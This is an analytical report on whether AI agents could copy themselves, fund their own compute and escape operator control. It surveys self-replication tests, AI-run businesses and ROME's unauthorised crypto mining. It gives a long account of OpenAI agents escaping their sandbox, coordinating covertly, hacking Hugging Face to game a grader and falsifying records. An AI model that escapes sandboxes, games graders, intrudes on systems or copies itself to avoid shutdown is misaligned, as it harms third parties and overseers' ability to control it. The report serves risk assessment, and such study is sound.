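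| *RepliBench*, 2025 | Simplified settings for separate tasks | Parts of every main step | Many parts completed, but no credible threat |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026 | Machines that were exploitable on purpose | Breaking in and setting up a copy | 81% for Anthropic's leading models, 33% for OpenAI's |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026 | Open-weight models and a vulnerable network | Taking over machines and continuing to spread | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
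| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | A small public model and devices with no login | Finding devices, installing the model and spreading | All eight machines in 4 of 5 trials |

A 90% success rate in one test and a finding of "no credible threat" in another can both be right. An open-weight model on a prepared machine already has its weights and somewhere to run, which are the two hardest things to get. A closed model has to obtain its weights from a company that is guarding them, and none of these tests tested a model against the full security of a leading AI company.

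Suppose an agent can install a copy nine times in ten once it has the weights and a machine, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the weights. Its overall chance of success is then below 0.1%, and even perfect installation would barely raise it. For closed models, the security of the weights probably matters far more than any of the headline success rates. The agent's chance of getting the weights could be much higher if it already works inside the company, with access to the systems that hold them.

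Anyone can already download and run an open-weight model without stealing it, so one more copy adds little risk by itself. The danger comes from a copy that nobody is responsible for and nobody can find.

### Copying without instructions

The success rates in the table all show what agents can do when asked to copy themselves. In the first Fudan study, neither model refused in any attempt, and Pan and colleagues recommend training models to refuse. That would help against a malicious user, but it might do little about a system that starts copying itself as a step towards some other goal, since there would be no request to refuse.

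There is much less evidence on whether an agent would copy itself unprompted after a fault. The closest test is a scenario in the 2025 study by Pan and colleagues. They gave an agent built on Qwen a file in which they told it that a new version would replace it, and that the old version would be shut down permanently because of the risk of self-replication. They asked it to analyse the file and "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent reasoned that a shutdown would interrupt its ongoing processes, and copied itself onto another machine.

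The instructions did not mention copying. Copying without being asked is more worrying than a high success rate on request, because real operators do ask software to keep services running, and the hosting example starts with a similar request. But the instruction was ambiguous, because "the system" could mean the old version or the service as a whole. An agent that took it to mean the old version had in effect been told to keep itself running. Pan and colleagues tried the scenario on one model and gave no success rate, so their test shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

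Their shutdown tests are even weaker evidence. In the 2025 study, the researchers told the agent to prevent its own process from being killed, and in a single run it arranged to come back after they stopped it. In the 2024 study, an agent copied itself before shutting down, but the researchers had arranged for it to be ordered to do so. Both results concern ability, since the researchers were the agents' operators and wanted them to survive, so neither agent was resisting its operators' wishes.

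A pure malfunction is even less likely to end in copying, because copying takes a long series of correct actions. Accidental failures probably look more like the agent that shut down its own model.

The share of malfunctions that lead to lasting independence, *q*, depends on how often agents attempt to copy themselves as well as on how often they succeed. Suppose that 1 malfunction in 10,000 leads to an attempt, and that 81% of attempts succeed. Copying then adds less than 1 in 10,000 to *q*, and better copying skills could raise that contribution by only about a quarter. If 1 malfunction in 10 led to an attempt, the same success rate would add about 8 percentage points. Laboratories have measured the success rate fairly often, but nobody has a good estimate of how often a malfunction would lead to an attempt.

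### Whether there is enough hardware

A common objection is that the most capable models are too big to hide. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, and models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill 10 terabytes, or the memory of 125 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting or seizing that many chips would be expensive and would probably attract attention quickly.

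But an AI system doesn't have to be that large to copy itself. At the same two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 gigabytes, which fits easily on one such chip, and compression can shrink it further. Models of this size are already public, and they are improving. No company controls where they run, so no company can shut them all down.

Zhou and Freeman ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so they put a small part of it on each one. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens (several hundred words) would take about 43 minutes to write.

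A large number of infected machines could make up for some of this. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than 2 million machines at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. If an AI worm took over that many and ran one copy of its model on every 15, it would have about 133,000 copies running. But according to 华尔街见闻, the researchers estimate that their combined processing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers.

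So the objection doesn't show that a self-copying AI could not exist outside a data centre, but it does give a better reason to think such a system could do only limited harm. A model spread over TV boxes would run slowly, and Nolan reports that the number of infected devices would double only every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to 2 million, assuming nobody tried to stop it.

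Small models are also less reliable. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the inexpensive computer that controls the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One home experiment proves very little, and the models that worry Zhou and Freeman are much larger. But the smallest models fit most easily on cheap hardware.

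A large model could avoid the size problem by leaving a smaller one behind, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test. The smaller model might not share the original's fault. A wrong goal would carry over only if the original passed it on, for example in its instructions to the new agent, and a less capable model might follow those instructions badly. To keep its full abilities, a system would still need powerful hardware and some way to pay for it or take it.

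## Agents that earn or take the resources they run on

An AI system that has left its operator's machines still needs computers to run on. It could earn money to pay for them, take over hardware that belongs to other people, or find a person willing to help. AI agents can already hold and spend money, but in trials with real customers they have mostly lost it. Taking resources may be easier. An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba used its developers' hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to.

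### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that pays its own way, and call it a near-term possibility. They define it as a persistent system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it works without live supervision.
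- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough money to run without a sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its methods when conditions change.

The agent in the paper keeps whatever goal its developer gave it, such as making money. The developer builds it to run alone and then gives up control of it, so it need not have malfunctioned. A malfunctioning agent would need the same tools, but would have to assemble them using whatever access its operator had given it.

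Qu and colleagues propose three mechanisms. The agent does paid work online, collects the income in a cryptocurrency wallet, and uses it to pay for servers and model use. Once it has saved enough, it rents another machine and starts a copy, which also has to earn money. Meanwhile, it monitors its results, tests changes to its code or strategy, and reverses any that make the results worse.

An agent that covers its costs but runs in one place is easy to stop, because the hosting company can switch it off however much money it has. Copying removes this weakness if new copies appear faster than people take old ones down. If each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and people remove each copy after 20 days on average, a line that begins with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out in a simple random model, because people may catch the first few early. With ten copies at the start,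 the chance drops to about 0.1%. Copying doesn't help an agent that runs at a loss, since every new copy loses money too.

Many of the tools an AI agent would need to earn money and pay for its own computing already exist. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it without needing a bank account, and some providers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency payments. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet and social media account. Most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a novelty cryptocurrency, so a change in one platform's rules could leave them without income.

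Agents are not yet reliable over long tasks, lack a safe way to modify themselves, and have not been shown to earn a steady profit. In 2025, leading agents completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then. Even an agent that overcame all these limits would be self-sufficient only economically, because it would still depend on people to power and repair the machines it rented.

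### What an agent has to earn

Qu and colleagues state the budget condition as an inequality. Over any chosen period, an agent pays its way if

expected income ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts.

An agent's computing cost depends on whether it runs its own model or buys access to someone else's. Suppose it runs its own on a server with eight specialised chips, each rented at an assumed $3 an hour. The server then costs 8 × $3 × 24 = $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, and the server would cost $384 a day at $2 per chip-hour or $960 at $5. If tools, fees and failed attempts add another 10%, the agent has to earn about $634 a day at the $3 price.

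Access to a hosted model is usually cheaper for a single agent than dedicated hardware, because the provider spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents tried to make money for 72 hours and used about $2,800 worth of model access, or $133 per agent per day. Purchases added about $17 per agent per day. Almost all the agents set themselves to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row, so a busier agent would probably cost more.

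An earlier trial suggests that running an agent can cost hundreds of dollars a day. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand a small app business. It processed 320.7 million tokens of input, earned nothing and lost $447. Its cash balance fell by about $100, so model use presumably accounts for most of the remaining $350. At the low end, Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model.

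| What the agent runs on | Approximate cost per day | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model on a rented eight-chip server, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour | $576 | Hosting company, payment service |
| A leading hosted model, busy for 24 hours | $350 | Model provider, hosting company, payment service |
| A leading hosted model, average of seven mostly idle agents | $133 | Model provider, hosting company, payment service |
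| A cheap hosted model at $1 an hour | $24 | Model provider, hosting company, payment service |

The cheaper options therefore give one more company, the model provider, the power to stop the agent. An agent could avoid depending on that provider by running a small model on modest hardware, but it would then have to earn enough to keep running with a less capable model.

### Shops and businesses run by AI

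The longest-running trial began with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge, and at first it lost money and sold tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, better tools and fixed procedures largely ended loss-making weeks. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts that people could run the office vending machine much better.

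But the agent had a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, and it had to check with a person before every purchase. It was about to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price when an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. The customers were also mostly friendly colleagues. When Wall Street Journal reporters got a similar machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

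Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee. AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so it was too early to judge the business. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's model use cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving no income to pay for coffee beans or wages.

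Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. It has to deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the top score, ending the year with an average of about $15,500. That shows an agent can keep a business going for a long time without losing track of it, which earlier models often could not do. But $15,500 is only about $43 per simulated day, a small fraction of the daily rent on an eight-chip server.

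In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000 in real money, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and the agents got no human help. They could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

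All 15 businesses lost money. The average loss was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses, $203 for Claude's and $256 for Gemini's. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and GPT-6.2 Astra made none. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts total revenue at $698. Even if Claude's five businesses earned all of it, they averaged only about $44 each a day before costs.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元, it had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan. Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The plan would not work for an agent that has to pay its own running costs, because those costs continue while it does nothing.

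The trial is weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year, because few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. The rules also barred some aggressive but legal selling. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the bank account, card and hosting, which an agent without an owner might struggle to get. In the laboratory tests of self-copying, identity checks were among the harder steps for models.

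Dishonest methods have not worked well so far. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 sent mass emails to job seekers, one of whom complained publicly. None of the seven agents earned any revenue, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so it is unknown whether anyone would have paid them.

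### Alibaba's ROME agent

An agent that takes its hardware needs much less income than one that pays for it. Somebody else covers the chips and electricity, so even a few dollars a day is profit.

Alibaba researchers trained an AI model called ROME to carry out long tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical paper on the model, reports that a firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal parts of the network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for digital coins.

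The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's records with their own logs, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with ROME using tools and running code. The agent had diverted chips from training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. Neither action was in its task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

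A general security system raised the alarm, while the developers' measurements of the training itself showed nothing unusual at that point. The developers explain how they traced the mining, but not which step stopped it. They later built a set of training examples in which an agent encounters a security risk during ordinary work and chooses a safe way to finish.

ROME clearly malfunctioned and had enough access to misuse expensive hardware, but it was far from self-sufficient. It ran on its developers' machines throughout, and they report no sign that it spent any coins on keeping itself running. It also didn't have to resist an attempt to remove it.

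It is harder to judge why ROME mined coins. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which fits the old argument that extra resources help with almost any goal. Yet mining took computing power away from training and had no obvious use in the tasks ROME was rewarded for. Training by trial and error can also produce odd actions that serve no plan. An agent that mines coins because it once found the procedure by chance is a security problem, but there is little reason to expect it to go on to rent a server.

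### Agents that spread as text files

An agent can also spread without copying its model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, describes this risk for agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold. A few text files containing an agent's instructions, character and memories distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. These files take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much.

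In the post's harmless example, a user asks an agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent sets up the server with the user's account, transfers its files and starts a second agent with the same character. Both agents send their requests to a model that stays with its provider. The copying becomes a problem if the user stops paying attention or the agent copies itself without being asked.

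Such agents could also evolve. An agent can edit its own files, and its copies inherit the changes. If a change makes an agent better at spreading or more inclined to spread, agents with that change will become more common, even if nobody intended it. The post compares the likely harm, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, to that of computer viruses, and calls a civilisational disaster unlikely.

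By default, these agents have no model under their own control and would probably call one of the leading commercial models, according to the author's reply to a comment. If every copy depends on one company's model, that company can stop them all by refusing their requests, without having to find the servers they run on. This would not work against a self-copying system with its own weights.

A provider can refuse to serve these agents only if it can recognise them among its ordinary customers, many of whom run legitimate agents with the same software. A refusal also leaves the agent's files intact, so the agent could continue with another provider or an open-weight model. Switching would probably weaken the agent if the leading models are much better at long tasks, but that advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

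A change of model might also remove the malfunction. If the fault is in the old model's weights, the new model may read the same files and behave well. A fault in the files, such as a misunderstood instruction that the agent has saved as its purpose, carries over to the new model. A provider that discovers a fault in its model can correct it for every copy at once, but a fault in the files could reappear wherever somebody runs them.

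### Who could refuse

An agent needs banks, hosting companies and model providers to keep serving it, which is a good reason to doubt that one could survive long. Suppose an agent depends on one provider of each kind, and each provider has a 10% chance per month of cutting it off. If the three decide independently and the agent can't replace a provider it loses, it has about a 2% chance of lasting a year.

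Spare accounts would make the agent much more likely to last. If it had two services of each kind, failed only when it lost both of a kind in the same month, and replaced any single loss before the next month, its chance of lasting a year would be about 70%. These numbers are invented, and real companies don't decide independently, since they share fraud warnings and the police can approach all of them at once. But the calculation shows why refusals work better when companies coordinate them.

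Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. An agent could spread its work over several companies and countries, and would only need to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time. They are probably right, but the threat to people depends on how many such agents there are and what they can reach, so making them rare would still be valuable.

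Cryptocurrency weakens the banks' power to refuse, because nobody can close a wallet the way a bank can close an account. But an agent still has to spend the money somewhere. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, which they would have to do mostly through the exchanges and companies that handle them. They also recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated renting.

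An agent can get round some refusals through crime, since it doesn't need a hosting company's consent to use stolen computing power or customers to get stolen money. But crime creates victims, who have reason to complain and look for the cause. The firewall's owner noticed ROME's mining, and email providers noticed Qwen's spam. A single refusal didn't stop Qwen, which went straight on to false invoices after losing its email.

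Human helpers may be the bigger gap, because they can open a bank account, pass an identity check or sign a lease for an agent. Qu and colleagues point to websites where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Some people might help for a share of the profits, and others out of conviction, like the young entrepreneur in *Personality Self-Replicators* who wants to build self-replicating agents and release them. A hired helper might not know that the employer is an AI system without an owner.

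Each helper can also quit, talk to the police or keep the money. If an agent depends on one helper, stopping that person is enough to stop the agent. If the helper understands what the agent is doing and keeps it running anyway, the police can arrest the helper, and the case starts to look more like ordinary crime than a malfunction that nobody can correct.

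## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together. OpenAI had given each of them a cybersecurity test to do alone and without internet access, and nobody had told them to attack another company. They went much further than Alibaba's ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency on its developers' own machines. The intrusion is probably the best-documented case of AI agents malfunctioning on a large scale and gaining unauthorized access. It is much weaker evidence that a faulty system could survive without its operator, because OpenAI supplied the computers that ran the agents' models.

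### Two months of warning signs

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a particular software weakness into a working attack. If the attack works, the agent can read hidden text, called the *flag*, and submit it as proof. To decide what safeguards a model needs before release, OpenAI tests what the model can do without them. It therefore ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. To contain each agent, it relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, which in this test had no direct connection to the internet.

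Agents had started getting around this isolation in May, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on May 12 asking other agents for it, in an internal service that should only have supplied software. Other agents found the note and left their own, so the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but word of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the next serious incident.

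On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the same service. A security alarm went off the next day. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept going until their traffic crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and told the software's maker about the flaw. The rebuild erased the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

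Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The main model involved had been trained while the old board and the internet access were available, and erasing the messages did not change what it had learned.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, though these agents used it with reduced safeguards.

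### The attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of these discovered the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

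Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board 1,188 times. Over the next few days they set up personal mailboxes, assigned one another work, and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After another agent accidentally posed as one of its peers, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

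At first, the agents mostly looked for ways to cheat on the test. They got into Hugging Face user accounts on July 10, hoping to find information about how the test worked. Early the next morning, one agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data and shared the discovery. The proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

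At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a deadline. The other agents continued, with much less activity, until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but the company did not know which model was responsible. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

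Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they gained full administrator control of a group of research computers. An alarm about unusual account activity went off at 12:03 that day, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connected the two incidents and notified Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on July 21, nearly two weeks after the agents regained internet access.

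### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass their test, so this was a case of reward hacking. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for a way to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the grader, although Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the agents and didn't check its results closely.

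The agents broke into another company to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating, which partly explains the agents' behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings for such openings increasingly often as training went on.

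Tasks that the agents couldn't solve made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

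Most programs would fail at an impossible task, but these agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing time to work for days. The longer OpenAI let a model reason, the more likely it was to end up on the board. There it met other agents that were willing to go further. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

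OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company's main safeguard against this kind of behaviour, *chain-of-thought monitoring*, was not switched on for these tests. In this method, software reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and flags anything suspicious. Before July, it covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight about this incident.

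No agent reported the attack to a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it looked like manipulation, but they expressed these refusals only on the board or in their private reasoning.

OpenAI left out the filters, the product instructions and the monitoring, all because this was an internal test. Carlucci and colleagues had warned that safeguards can weaken together when the same policies govern all of them, and that is roughly what happened here. This left the sandbox as almost the only safeguard containing the agents, and it had already failed in May and June.

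### Malfunction and access

The incident clearly meets the first of the five conditions. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing grade however they could. This was misalignment, and the faulty tasks contributed to it. The agents had not simply misunderstood the rules. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond their task, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

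A pure malfunction would probably have ended much sooner. Turning a broken task into an attack on another company required agents with a goal and a lot of skill.

The agents also met the access condition, mostly by their own efforts. OpenAI had given them a sandbox and a way to install software. From there they reached one another, the internet, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, Hugging Face, and finally OpenAI's own research computers. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. OpenAI had tried to do this, but the limits depended on software with previously unknown flaws, which the agents found.

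This weakens the objection that a malfunctioning agent can only do as much as its operator allows, which may be true of most agents but wasn't true of these. The agents also sought access for its own sake, or at least for later use. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources, as Omohundro's argument predicts.

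### Continued running

It is harder to say whether the agents kept running past the point at which OpenAI would have stopped them. They were doing a test that OpenAI had started, on computers it paid for, and each had a limited budget. They did not have to hide to keep running. But OpenAI stopped them on July 19 and would surely have done so on July 8 if it had understood what they were doing, so in that sense they ran for 11 days too long.

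Individual agents started and stopped during that time, but their projects continued. The agent that started the main board left a file of notes for a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents set up small programs that would send information back to the board after the agents' own runs had ended. On July 19, agents that had not taken part in the original work found material that earlier agents had left behind. These agents, built on a different OpenAI model, used the material to regain administrator access without having to repeat that work.

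Bengio and colleagues had described how agents lose track of their progress on longer tasks, and shared notes offer a way around this limit. An agent that can work for two days can contribute to a two-week project if someone keeps starting new agents. OpenAI unknowingly did this when it launched further batches on July 10 and 11, and many of the new agents found the board and joined in. The agents did not need to copy themselves, because OpenAI was already running thousands of copies of the same model.

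The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Some with small remaining budgets volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the grader. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its own chance of passing was probably already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the argument about the chess robot, because an agent that believes it has already lost has no reason to protect itself. These agents also cared about helping their peers. But a group of agents could still be hard to get rid of even if its members readily sacrifice themselves.

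### Resistance to removal

There are no reports that the agents resisted when people shut them out. After Hugging Face cancelled their access on July 13, some noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One considered creating a new credential but decided to wait, and another told the board that this line of work was no longer viable. OpenAI was able to stop the ExploitGym runs once its staff decided to, and neither investigation describes an agent trying to prevent this.

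Removing everything took longer. OpenAI had to disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, rebuild a group of computers, and block ExploitGym from starting again. On July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. It later found another, little-used version of the model and shut it down on July 29. Staff had apparently overlooked this version, and there is no sign that it was hiding. A system with hosted self-sufficiency could also last because staff overlooked it.

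July 6 is the more worrying precedent. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents recreated the board and the internet access within two days. No agent had resisted removal. The behaviour came back because OpenAI restarted the same model on the same kind of task. If a malfunction is in the model's weights, stopping the running agents is only a temporary fix unless the operator also withdraws or retrains the model.

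The agents had also learned to falsify records of their actions, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents meant to fool the grader rather than people. But investigators rely on such records to find out what an agent has done, so an agent that could falsify them on a larger scale would be much harder to track down.

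### Where the model ran

Lasting independence would have required the agents to run their model on hardware OpenAI didn't control. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any agent copying a model's weights or running a model on outside hardware. OpenAI's technical report mentions weights only when it explains how the company secured them afterwards.

The agents stored files in an account on another company's service and ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and in the Modal customer's application. Those programs followed instructions from the agents, whose reasoning took place at OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped the runs on July 11, some programs and stolen data would have remained on other people's machines, but no agent would have been left to direct the programs.

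This doesn't prove that nobody's weights were at risk. Wijk and colleagues were not investigating the extent of the security breach, and their study ended on July 13, six days before agents took control of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's own report covers those days, and the company would have had good reason to look for stolen weights. It reported none, which is fairly reassuring, though a direct statement that no weights had left would be better.

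This was at most a partial case of hosted self-sufficiency. The agents never earned money, paid for a server or moved their model to stolen hardware. They had little reason to, because OpenAI was supplying more computing power than they could easily have found elsewhere, and running the model on a hijacked server would not have helped them pass the test. The incident provides very little evidence about whether they could have done these things if they had tried.

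### The harm

The damage was serious for Hugging Face but far from catastrophic. Agents took private code and data, and gained credentials for its databases, cloud services and staff messaging system. They also proposed a change to one of its private code repositories, but it was closed before reaching any live product. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services. Neither investigation estimates the cost of the damage, and nothing in them suggests that it came close to $1.4 billion, the threshold at which Stix and colleagues would stop calling the incident a deviation.

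The agents could have done more damage than they did. One of them realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it went on using stolen credentials. Destruction also wouldn't have helped the agents, which were looking for information. Agents with the same access but fewer scruples, or a goal that called for destroying data, might have shut down a service that many AI developers depend on.

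The incident fully meets two of the five conditions, malfunction and access, and partly meets a third, continued running. The agents did not resist removal in any strong sense, and the harm was well below the level the argument is about.

### Warning shot or badly contained test

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says its models can now break through several computer systems when safeguards are inadequate, and it expects many other models, including open-source ones, to catch up soon. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) was still on hold.

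Some people were unimpressed by OpenAI's announcement, including the security expert Marcus Hutchins. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes him calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He suspected OpenAI of treating any publicity as good publicity. An AI company can benefit from a story about how powerful its models are, but OpenAI also had to admit that its staff had noticed the warning signs and let the test continue, which reflects badly on its safety work.

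A stronger sceptical argument is that this was just a badly contained test. OpenAI told a model with reduced safeguards to hack, gave it impossible tasks and a huge amount of time, and didn't monitor what it wrote. Ordinary customers don't use AI this way. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of circumstances.

OpenAI also has some evidence that its products are safer. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI examined.

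This is a large effect, but the figure comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI says only that the rate *can* fall this much, without giving the starting rate. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 would start an attack in the test set-up, and that the product set-up cuts this to 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 agents work side by side and act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them starts an attack. In July, however, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. Fewer would presumably join under the product's instructions, but we can't infer how a large group would behave from a rate for individual agents.

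The comparison also used hacking tasks, which already involve attacking computers. An agent asked to make a spreadsheet has much less reason to break into anything, so the risk in everyday use could be even lower. However, the first agent to leave a note in May was looking for a missing file, and an agent that tried to break through the sandbox a few days earlier was filling in a spreadsheet.

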